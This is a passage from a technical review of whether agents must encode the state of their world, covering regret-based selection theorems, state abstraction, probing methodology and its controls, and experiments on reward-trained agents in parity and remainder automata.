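
| Attempts covered by one choice | Chance that more than half succeed | Regret from always choosing wrongly | Largest w that 5% regret allows |
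|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.9% | No limit |
| 100 | 0.54 | 15% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 62% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.05 |

The bias in each attempt is the same in every row. With 10,000 attempts, the agent faces almost the same question that the observer asked of her data, and to do well it has to know the answer before the attempts begin. In a parity world whose source produced 1s 51% of the time, the agent would have to learn this bias if it also had to bet on whether the next 10,000 bits would contain more 1s than 0s.

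Nayebi's theorems require low regret only on average over a collection of bets, whereas Richens and colleagues require it on every goal. Requiring it only on average is more realistic, but it lets an agent neglect bets that seldom come up. Suppose one bet in ten has a margin of 0.25 and the agent incurs no regret on the rest. With an average regret of 5%, w can then be as high as 0.75 on the rare bets, which is worse than guessing. The average would have to fall to 1% to limit w to 0.15.

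### What the agent must remember

The same calculation applies to memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation and leave the agent in the same internal state, which Nayebi calls aliasing. The agent must then bet the same way after both. If a bet has a win probability of at least 1/2 + m after one history and at most 1/2 − m after the other, any change that improves the agent's betting after one history worsens it after the other. The two values of w add up to 1, so they average 1/2, and the average regret is at least half of 4m/(1 + 2m).

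In the parity world, the strings (0, 1) and (1, 1) end with the same bit but have different parities. An agent with one move left can bet on whether picking 0 will earn the reward. It certainly will after (1, 1) and certainly won't after (0, 1). An agent whose memory merges the two strings loses half of the best possible success rate on average, however it bets. With a margin of 0.25, the loss is at least a third. An agent with low regret on such pairs of histories therefore can't have a memory that merges many of them.

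This theorem is closer than the earlier ones to what probing experiments test, because it concerns the agent's internal state at a given moment. However, it does not determine the form of that state. Two histories with different parities must lead to different activations, but a linear function may not be able to separate them.

Simple bets also don't force an agent to know exact probabilities. An agent that always backs the likelier side needs to know only which side that is, so it makes the same choices whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between an event and a lottery with a stated chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, an observer can infer a probability between 70% and 80%. The guarantee is precise only for excellent agents. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error (root mean squared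 error) is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 5%, the bound rises to 0.32, which is hardly informative for a number between 0 and 1.

All of these results set a minimum, and an agent may encode much more than its bets require. Nayebi shows that two agents with very low regret must have matching memories, up to a relabelling of their states, but only if both keep nothing beyond the distinctions that the bets test. The competence assumption does not guarantee that agents meet this condition.

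### Distinctions that the goals never test

Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish two states if its goals never depend on the difference. Reinforcement-learning theory studies this limit as state abstraction, which means treating different states as one. The mildest useful abstraction is bisimulation, which keeps everything that affects future outcomes and which Rosas and colleagues applied to the deck of cards. A coarser abstraction keeps only what affects the value of each action, and the coarsest of the three keeps only what affects which action is best.

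The coarse abstractions can discard facts the agent will need later. Halfway through a run of the parity task, the agent's best chance of success is 0.75 whether the count is even or odd, and whichever bit it picks next. By both goal-based standards, the parity is irrelevant until the last step, but an agent that forgot it halfway could not recover it. The standard definitions assume that the agent receives the full state at every step, so it can drop a fact and observe it again when it matters. When part of the state is hidden, the agent has to remember such facts even while they make no difference to its present choice.

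*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) was an early test of which abstractions language models keep. In a task described in text, the models had to move objects between containers until they reached a specified arrangement. The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations to detect facts about the full state of the containers, facts needed to predict how the world would change, and facts that mattered only for choosing the next action towards the goal. Both fine-tuning on the task and more advanced pre-training strengthened the models' tendency to keep the goal-related abstractions at the expense of the world's full state and dynamics.

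We would expect this from the theory, since the models had one type of goal and the discarded facts did not affect it. The theory does not require it, though, because a model could keep the extra facts without performing worse. A language model can also drop facts unusually easily, since the text stays in its input and can be reread. The test covered one small text world and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about what current models keep.

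### Information that the environment stores

An agent may also not need to encode a fact that it can look up in the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation which guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who folds the corner of a page and later sees the fold can be sure that she once saw the page unfolded. Martin and colleagues prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without making the next observation harder to predict.

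Martin and colleagues tested the idea with agents that had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell displayed a faint, fixed pattern of noise, and the agent saw the cells around it. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Some worlds had a visible path on the ground and others had none. The agents chose each action from the current view, with no memory of earlier ones. They tested simple linear agents with 16 to 576 adjustable weights per action, as well as small neural networks, and ran each combination thirty times. An agent counted as having externalised memory if it earned at least as much with a path as a larger agent of the same design earned without one.

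The effect was clearest when the path was the shortest route to the goal. With that path, linear agents with 16 weights per action earned more than agents with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, linear agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. Other markings helped less consistently. A slightly roundabout path, a random path and a set of geometric landmarks each allowed some smaller agents to match larger ones. A path that led towards the goal and then turned away helped some linear agents but none of the neural networks. Martin and colleagues argue that the agents were not simply following paths, because even a random path, which leads nowhere in particular, helped some of them.

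In a final experiment, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. Linear agents of one size, with 256 weights per action, met the test for externalised memory. The reward did not encourage the agents to leave a trail or to use it.

Martin and colleagues measured memory as the number of weights an agent needs to learn a good policy, which is different from the amount it must remember during a run. The experimenters provided the fixed paths, so these work more like signposts than records of the agent's past. Linear agents with fewer weights also had a smaller field of view. The fading trail is the best example of an agent using the world to store its own history, but it has the least statistical support.

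The experiments show that an agent's success can depend on information it holds only briefly. A researcher who found no encoding of the route in such an agent could not conclude that the route was irrelevant to its behaviour. The parity agent that makes the count even on each of its turns relies on the world similarly, because it arranges the state so that it can forget everything before its last move.

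### Agents smaller than their worlds

Some facts matter to an agent's goals but do not fit in its memory. Martin and colleagues define a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states and a fixed channel that filters what it observes. An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2^b internal states, so if it meets more situations than that, it must alias some of them, meaning it represents them with the same state. The robot with the deck of thirteen cards would need 33 bits to store the full order and 11 bits to store the pattern of red and black. With 8 bits, it has 256 states for 1,716 colour patterns, so it must alias some patterns.

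Nayebi's theorem implies that an agent incurs regret when it merges situations that a bet distinguishes, so it does best to merge situations that bets seldom distinguish. For example, an agent might have one bit of memory and two facts to track, the parity of a string and the value of its first bit. Nine bets in ten depend on the parity and one in ten depends on the first bit, and an agent that knows the relevant fact always wins. The agent does best to store the parity and guess the first bit. It then loses, on average, half of the bets that depend on the first bit, for an average regret of 5%. An evaluator who saw only the average might correctly call this agent capable, even though it has no information about the first bit.

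Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs an accurate model to succeed at long goals, so nobody can guarantee such success in a domain too complex or unpredictable to model accurately. An agent in such a domain has to keep learning as it acts, or settle for shorter goals that a coarser model can support.

### Fitness and truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a related claim about animals, that natural selection favours perceptions that track fitness, meaning the payoff for survival and reproduction, over perceptions that track the true state of the world. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues compare two strategies. An agent using the "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world from a percept, then acts on the payoff of that state. An agent using the "fitness-only" strategy acts on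 the average payoff that goes with each percept. They prove that, over all possible payoff functions, the fitness-only strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of percepts. For 100 percepts, this lower bound is about 98%.

Truthful percepts can be less useful to an animal than percepts based on payoff. Suppose the amount of some resource is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the payoff is highest at 50 because too little and too much are both harmful. The animal has only two percepts. If they divide the amounts truthfully into "low" and "high", the average payoff is the same for both, so the percepts don't help it choose. If they divide the amounts into "middling" (25 to 75) and "extreme", the animal can pick the better option, although it can't tell a shortage from a glut.

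The main objection to this argument is that it holds the payoff function fixed. Animals have many needs, which change faster than their senses can evolve. Suppose the same animal sometimes needs as much of the resource as it can get. For that need, "middling" and "extreme" have equal average payoffs, and "low" and "high" are the useful percepts. An animal with both needs does best with both distinctions, which together divide the amounts into four quarters in their true order. Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl (2022) supported this objection with evolutionary simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*.

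Nayebi's result leads to the same conclusion for artificial agents, since a wider family of tasks forces an agent to keep more distinctions. Hoffman's claim is therefore most plausible for a creature with one need or a network trained on one reward. Even with both needs, though, the animal has only a weak reason to tell an amount of 30 from one of 40, and no reason to register properties of the resource that don't affect any payoff.

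## How probes test whether a fact is encoded

The selection theorems do not specify what form a fact takes inside an agent. To find out what a particular trained network encodes, researchers have to examine its activations, usually with a probe.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a fact and obtains a label for it at every step. In the parity world, the experimenter's program stores the labels. Other labels can be obtained only after the episode (one run of the task) ends. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One fact they tested for was whether the agent would step onto a given square again, and if so, from which direction. They took these labels from the record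 of each finished episode.

A probe's accuracy can depend on which fact researchers choose to test. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes probes on a network that works with sudoku-style grids of 81 cells. Probes for the state of single cells never became perfect, but probes for facts about larger units of the grid were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. A researcher who had tested only single cells would have underestimated what the network encodes.

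The next step is to record the frozen network's activations, which requires choosing a layer and a moment. Bush and colleagues' agent has three layers and goes through three rounds of computation before each move. They recorded the activations after the last round and trained separate probes for each layer.

The researcher then splits the recordings into training and test data by episode. Neighbouring steps in an episode often have similar activations and the same label, so splitting the steps at random would put near-copies of the test cases into the training data. Allchin used 70% of the episodes for training and 30% for testing. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

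The fourth step is to fit a restricted probe. The smallest probe for the Sokoban agent receives only the 32 activations for one square and chooses among five answers (four directions and "never"), so it has 160 adjustable weights. Finally, the researcher compares the probe's score with controls, which show what score to expect if the network had learned nothing about the fact.

### Recovery and selectivity

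A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because a probe can often be right without using any information from the network. Suppose a parity agent takes half of all turns and makes the count even on each of them, while the count is even after half of the source's turns. The count is then even at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of steps, so a probe that always answered "even" would be right 75% of the time.

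Allchin corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate).

The majority rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is 0 for a probe that does no better than the majority rate and 1 for a perfect probe.

Selectivity corrects for what the probe can learn by itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a control task, which has the same set of answers but arbitrary labels, and subtracts:

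selectivity = accuracy − control-task accuracy.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on parity | 95% | 95% |
| Majority rate | 75% | 75% |
| Recovery | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the control task | 78% | 93% |
| Selectivity | 17 points | 2 points |

Probe B learns arbitrary labels almost as well as it learns parity, so its 95% score may mostly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn labels. Probe A's result is better evidence about the network.

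When a fact has several classes of unequal size, researchers often replace accuracy with another metric. Most Sokoban squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

### Why a strong probe shows too little

If a recurrent network with random weights produces different activations for every string of thirty bits, a strong enough probe with enough data could recover the bits and compute a count from them, even though the network has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that such a probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. An unrestricted probe therefore tests whether a fact can be recovered from the activations, and its success is not evidence that the network learned the fact.

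Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this precise for BERT, a language model. They assume that BERT never produces the same activations for two different inputs, which is very likely for lists of hundreds of real numbers. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions. The activations cannot contain more information about a fact F than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. But someone could also compute the sentence from the activations, so

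I(F; activations) = I(F; sentence).

A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. It would produce the same result on an untrained network that gives every sentence different activations.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang addressed this difficulty by measuring how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They studied ELMo, an earlier language model, using probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The probe can solve this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

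| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags the three probes scored almost the same, so the large one gained almost nothing from its capacity to memorise. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and a network with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Using only the simplest probe there would miss some of the information.

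Control-task accuracy also depends on the network. By Hewitt and Liang's figures, the same kind of linear probe predicted random tags with 71.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second and 75.7% from an untrained version. They suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

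Agents in small worlds have no vocabulary, so researchers need other controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a parity experiment in which each sequence received the complete label history of another sequence. Probes reached at least 99.97% on the real labels and stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on the exchanged ones. If the test sequences are new, no probe, however powerful, could learn the exchanged labels. This control therefore guards against leaks and labels that a probe could guess from the position in the sequence, but it reveals little about whether the probe could compute parity by itself.

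### The dispute over probe strength

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. A probe's predictions give only a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best probe available. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a network encoding the answer. They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

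Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed the limits of this approach. They compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of extracting the information from limited data, and conclude that researchers should define ease of extraction.

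Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed a definition that can serve this purpose. It begins with a set V of permitted prediction functions, such as all linear probes. H_V(F) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that a function in V can achieve without seeing the activations Z, and H_V(F | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with them. The usable information is the difference:

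I_V(Z → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | Z).

If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text. A reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

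In the parity world, let V be the linear probes and Z the thirty raw bits. No single bit is correlated with the parity, so a linear probe can do no better than give even and odd a probability of 50% each, and the usable information is 0 bits. If a network counts the 1s and stores the parity in one unit, a linear probe can read it from that unit, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a network that has counted the 1s from one that has only copied its input.

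Pimentel and colleagues are right about total information, but the effect of training concerns usable information. How much information is usable depends on V, the set of probes allowed, and nobody has a neutral way to choose it. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. But several later layers together can compute much more than a linear probe, so the network may still be able to use a fact that the probe misses.

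*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) allows strong probes but measures how much effort they need. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block is uncompressed and takes one bit per label for a fact with two values. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and it is low if the probe learns quickly.

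In an invented example, probes on two networks each send 1,000 parity labels. The first probe sends 100 labels at 1 bit each, and has then learned enough to send the other 900 at 0.1 bits each, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. The second is no better than chance until it has trained on 800 labels, so its total is 800 + 200 × 0.1 = 820 bits. If both probes were trained on all 1,000 labels, they might be equally accurate.

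Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment. On ELMo's lowest layer, a strong probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten versions of the probe, but the random tags never had the shorter description length. Description length also separated trained from randomised networks more clearly than accuracy did in most comparisons, except in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A second way of calculating description length, which includes the bits needed to send the probe itself, gave one randomised layer a slightly shorter code than its trained counterpart.

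### Raw observations and untrained networks

Researchers can also compare probes on an agent's activations with the same kind of probe on unlearned input. Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw Sokoban board, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better. Giving both kinds of probe a 3 × 3 patch of squares instead of a single square improved the baseline considerably but barely improved the probes on the agent, which suggests that the agent stores information about a square in the activations for that square.

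A probe's score on a trained network should be compared with its score on an untrained one, as well as on raw observations, because even random weights may make the input easier to read. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a network trained to design molecules with an untrained copy. Linear probes read every chemical property almost as well from the untrained copy, with a difference of at most 0.036. For the main property, drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Without this comparison, a high score for the trained network could have been mistaken for evidence that it had learned chemistry.

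This problem is worse in wider networks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can read hidden variables from a sufficiently wide random network as well as from a trained one. With enough random features to combine, even a linear probe can fit many functions.

Comparison with an untrained network can also confirm that training contributed to a probe's score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) re-examines whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, encodes where places are on the map. Probes scored only slightly higher on the trained network's layers than on randomly reinitialised ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random results. Training therefore had an effect, though a much smaller one than the raw probe score suggests.

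### The definition of a learned world model

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model makes this kind of comparison part of the concept. It has four components:

- the world W, such as the complete state of the parity program
- the data X that an observation function α produces from the world, such as the bits the agent receives
- the activations Z that the first part of the network, f, computes from the data
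- a simplified description M of the world, such as "even" or "odd"

An observer can get from the world to the description directly, with a function φ that reads the stored parity. The other route goes through the network, where a probe g computes the description from the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer, at least approximately:

φ(w) = g(f(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

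Both φ and g must come from sets of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Otherwise, the researcher could pick any function g and call its output the description.

Li and colleagues separate the world from the data because they call the model *learned* only if no comparably simple function gives the same answer from the data X. Parity can meet this condition, since no linear function of thirty raw bits gives their parity. A fact such as "the last bit was a 1" does not qualify because it is already in the input, and a probe that reads it from the activations shows only that the network kept it.

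Data can contain information about quantities that were never measured directly. Suppose a network receives readings of a pendulum's angle, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the network's activations. The speed is roughly proportional to the difference between two consecutive readings, so a linear function of the input would approximate it too. Li and colleagues cite a general theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state has n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state.

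Li and colleagues' other example is text, where counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relationships such as country and capital. They therefore say more work is needed to establish that language models have *learned* their maps of the world. The Pythia comparison partly answers this objection by showing that training mattered, but it doesn't show that the network did more than absorb word counts.

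The comparison between Z and X can also be unfair. If the network has 30 inputs and 128 activations, a linear function of the activations has more weights to adjust than one of the inputs. Li and colleagues suggest adding to the comparison a random function that turns the input into a list as long as Z, which amounts to using an untrained network as a baseline.

The definition of a world model covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions. It is based on activations, while some tests judge a world model by behaviour, for example after fine-tuning. A world model can be local, meaning that it holds only for some kinds of input. Whether the network uses the world model is a separate condition.

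### What a negative result needs

A failed probe is only weak evidence that a fact is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in summarising the literature. Stronger evidence requires several further checks.

An agent can encode a fact only if its observations carry information about that fact. If an agent sees only the last eight bits of a longer sequence, and a probe fails to find the parity of the whole sequence, it would be wrong to blame the agent's training.

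Researchers also need to check that the architecture can track the fact when trained with supervision, and this check can mislead if it uses too few training samples. One of Allchin's worlds, based on the rule that checks the last digit of a barcode, has 20 hidden states. With 10,000 training samples, the supervised network fitted poorly, which suggested that the architecture could not track the state. With 104,000 samples it reached 100%, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the probe of the reward-trained agent stayed at chance.

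Another check is to run the probe on a network known to encode the fact. For example, a programming error could shift the labels by one step, so that each one gives the parity after the *next* bit. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probe would be right half the time even on a network that tracks parity perfectly. Allchin's results on comparison agents, which were trained with an extra loss for the true state, rule out errors of this kind. His parity probe scored 0.28 above the majority rate on these agents, but only 0.01 above it on agents from his weakest training method.

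A linear probe can miss a fact that a network encodes nonlinearly. For example, a network might store the parity of the first fifteen of thirty bits in one unit and the parity of the last fifteen in another. The sum of all thirty is odd when exactly one of the two halves is odd, and a linear probe on the two units can be right for at most three of the four combinations. A probe with one small hidden layer can get all four right. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes predicted a language model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy, slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which combines activations from many positions in the text, reached 87.98%. A stronger probe needs its own controls, and this one had a random-label baseline.

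Recordings of the agent's normal behaviour may not include every state a probe needs to distinguish. If a researcher recorded the parity agent only after its own turns, the count would always be even, and no probe could learn to tell odd from even. Off-policy data, such as random play, includes both states. But random play can put an agent in situations it rarely met in training, where an encoding that normally works might fail. Using both kinds of data is therefore best, as *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does with random and expert behaviour.

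Allchin measured how much these choices matter by training five agents in each of 153 randomly generated small worlds. Using a linear probe on data from the agents' own behaviour, he found that average recovery was below 0.5 in 106 worlds. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of these remained below 0.5. With a linear probe on data from random play, 102 of them did, but ten other worlds also fell below 0.5. The choice of probe and data therefore changed the result for some worlds but not for most. He also merged states that an optimal agent could treat alike, in case the probe was testing for distinctions that the task did not need, and no classification changed.

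Several seeds are necessary because training starts from random weights, so the same method may produce an encoding in one run and not in another. Even five failures leave considerable doubt, because a method that succeeds 45% of the time would fail in all five runs with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Using too few test cases can also hide a weak encoding. With 400 independent cases and a fact that is true half the time, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.5 points, so a probe with a true accuracy of 53% would usually be indistinguishable from guessing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that control tasks protect against false positives, but a negative finding requires calculating how weak an encoding the probe could have detected.

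The table lists the conclusions that different combinations of results permit.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| An unrestricted probe succeeds | The fact is available to the agent |
| A restricted probe succeeds, and does as well on the raw observations | The network has preserved the fact, but there is no evidence that it learned it |
| A restricted probe succeeds, and does as well on an untrained copy | The input and the architecture make the fact readable, and there is no evidence that training helped |
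| A restricted probe succeeds and does clearly better than on all the controls | The network has learned to encode the fact, but may not use it |
| A linear probe fails, and a small nonlinear probe does clearly better than its controls | The network encodes the fact in a form that is not linear |
| The probe fails on the agent and on a network known to encode the fact | There is something wrong with the procedure, and the result reveals nothing about the agent |
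| The probe fails, and the same architecture also fails when trained on labels | The architecture or the supervised training may be at fault, so the failure cannot be blamed on reward |
| The probe succeeds for some seeds and fails for others | The training method can produce the encoding, but not reliably |
| Linear and nonlinear probes fail for every seed, on the agent's own behaviour and on random play, and the checks on availability, capacity and the probe succeed | The trained agents probably do not encode the fact in any form that these probes could detect |

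## What agents trained by reward learn about the state of their world

Allchin ran most of these checks on agents that learn from reward. His study is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, posted in July 2026 and revised in September, and no other group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal. He found that agents trained by reward often fail to learn the state of their world, even when the same kind of network learns it perfectly from labels. Whether they learn it depends on the training method and on how the world's states change.

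### Reward, probe and labels

The parity world belongs to a family of worlds called finite automata. Each has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the agent earns the reward only if the run ends in one of them. In the main experiments, as in the parity world, the agent receives every symbol and picks about half of them. Training runs last 4 to 32 steps.

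Allchin takes three measurements in each world. The first is a score, which is the agent's success rate divided by the best achievable rate. To find the best rate, let V(q, r) be the chance of success under best play from state q with r steps left, and let c be the chance that the agent picks the next symbol. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Before that,

V(q, r) = c × (highest V after any symbol) + (1 − c) × (average V over all symbols),

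where each V on the right has r − 1 steps left. For parity, where the best rate is 0.75, random play scores 0.67.

The second measurement is the probe margin, a linear probe's accuracy minus the majority rate on recordings of the agent's own behaviour. The third is supervised capacity, measured on random play.

His other main world treats the bits as a binary number, and its state is the remainder after division by 3. Appending a 0 doubles the number, and appending a 1 doubles it and adds one. The agent succeeds if the final number is a multiple of 3. From a remainder of 2, neither bit leads to a multiple of 3, so a good agent has to plan ahead to avoid that remainder, whereas in the parity world only the last choice matters. In the remainder world, best play succeeds in about 69% of long runs and random play in a third of them, so random play scores about 0.48.

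The recurrent network learned both states perfectly when trained on labels, so a lack of capacity would not explain a low probe margin in a copy trained by reward.

### Weak and strong training

Allchin's weaker training method, A2C, makes an action more likely if the run that contained it ended better than expected. The stronger method, PPO, estimates each action's contribution more carefully and limits how far a single update can change the agent. He also varied whether every step gets full credit for the final reward or earlier steps get less.

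| Training of the recurrent network | Parity: score | Parity: probe margin | Remainder by 3: score | Remainder by 3: probe margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, less credit for earlier steps | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| A2C, full credit, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
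| PPO, less credit for earlier steps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, ten A2C agents that trained for five times as long still scored the same as random play, and the probe barely beat the majority rate. Their scores show they had not found a useful shortcut, although Allchin describes such agents as stuck in one. On remainders, the longer training was enough, and the score and the probe margin rose together.

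PPO raised both the score and the probe margin with the reward unchanged, which showed that Allchin had been wrong to conclude from earlier weak results that a single reward at the end of a run cannot teach an agent the state. Before running this test, he had written down two possible explanations for the weak results, a weak training method and the sparse reward, and had fixed the test that would decide between them. The agents still varied a great deal. The parity margin of 0.20 is an average over five agents, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11.

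A margin of 0.20 is also closer to the maximum than it looks, because the majority rate rises when an agent keeps the count even. The comparison agents, which were trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state, reached only 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on remainders. Agents that received an extra reward at every step, computed from the true state and the best play, reached 0.30 and 0.35. But their training signal already contained the state, so these encodings are not spontaneous.

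Larger divisors give worlds with more states. The table shows how well PPO agents performed when given only the final reward, and what share of the comparison agents' probe margin they reached. The random-play scores follow from Allchin's figures for each world.

| Number of states | Random-play score | PPO score | Probe margin | Share of the comparison agents' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
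| 3 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The share falls unevenly, and the agents in the middle rows varied too much for their order to mean much. But with 11 states, the PPO agents' margin was less than a third of the comparison agents' margin. The extra loss raised the score in that case by 0.43, to about 0.89, so the same network could both learn the state and act on it.

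### How later random bits hide the value of an early action

The number of states alone does not explain these failures. The remainder after division by 2 is the last bit, so that world has two states, like the parity world, yet PPO agents learn it easily. The two worlds differ in their transition tables. In the last-bit world, a 0 leads to the same state from either starting point, so it merges the two states and makes the earlier history irrelevant. In the parity world, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves both unchanged, so no symbol merges them.

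In a permutation automaton, each symbol only rearranges the states, so no symbol merges two of them. An agent in such a world has to keep track of the whole sequence. Before training an agent, anyone with the transition table can check whether any symbol merges two states.

Allchin suggests that these worlds are hard because reward carries too little information about early actions. Suppose a parity agent picks a bit with ten steps left. Its choice affects the final state in every run, but if the source picks any of the later bits at random, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose. The choice changes the expected reward only if the agent also picks all ten remaining bits, which has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

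Allchin proves a general version for permutation automata. With s steps left, the average learning signal from an action is at most a constant times

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s,

where c is again the agent's share of the picks. The number σ is the factor by which one random symbol can shrink the differences between the states' chances of success. It is 0 for parity, 0.5 for remainders by 3 and about 0.81 for remainders by 5. With ten steps left and c at 0.5, the expression comes to about 0.001, 0.06 and 0.37.

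This fits the finding that longer training helped on remainders after division by 3 but not on parity. It doesn't explain why the larger counters are harder, because under random play the effect of a state on the chance of success halves with each additional bit for every odd divisor.

The final action always affects the reward, but a parity agent learns little from this at first. The agent is rewarded for picking 0 after an even count and 1 after an odd count. Over all histories, the two actions have the same average reward, so the reward gives no consistent direction to a network that does not yet distinguish even from odd.

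The proof also assumes that the agent's later actions ignore the symbols that come after the action in question. A parity agent could violate this assumption by repeating a random bit on its next turn, which would cancel the bit out and require remembering only that bit. Allchin therefore presents the argument as a candidate mechanism and does not claim that it makes learning impossible. Some other worlds don't have this problem. If an accepting state has no exit, for example, an early action that reaches it settles the reward, whatever random symbols follow.

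### The test on 153 new worlds

Allchin tested whether permutation structure predicts failure in the same 153 random worlds he used to compare probes. The worlds have three to seven states and two or three symbols, and he classified each from its table before training recurrent PPO agents in it. He kept only worlds in which best play clearly beats random play, and he checked that the network could learn the states from labels. He counted the agents as having missed the state in a world if their average recovery there was below 0.5.

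| Type of world | Worlds | Agents missed the state | State recovered, low score | State recovered, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low control | 65 | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation, high control | 38 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

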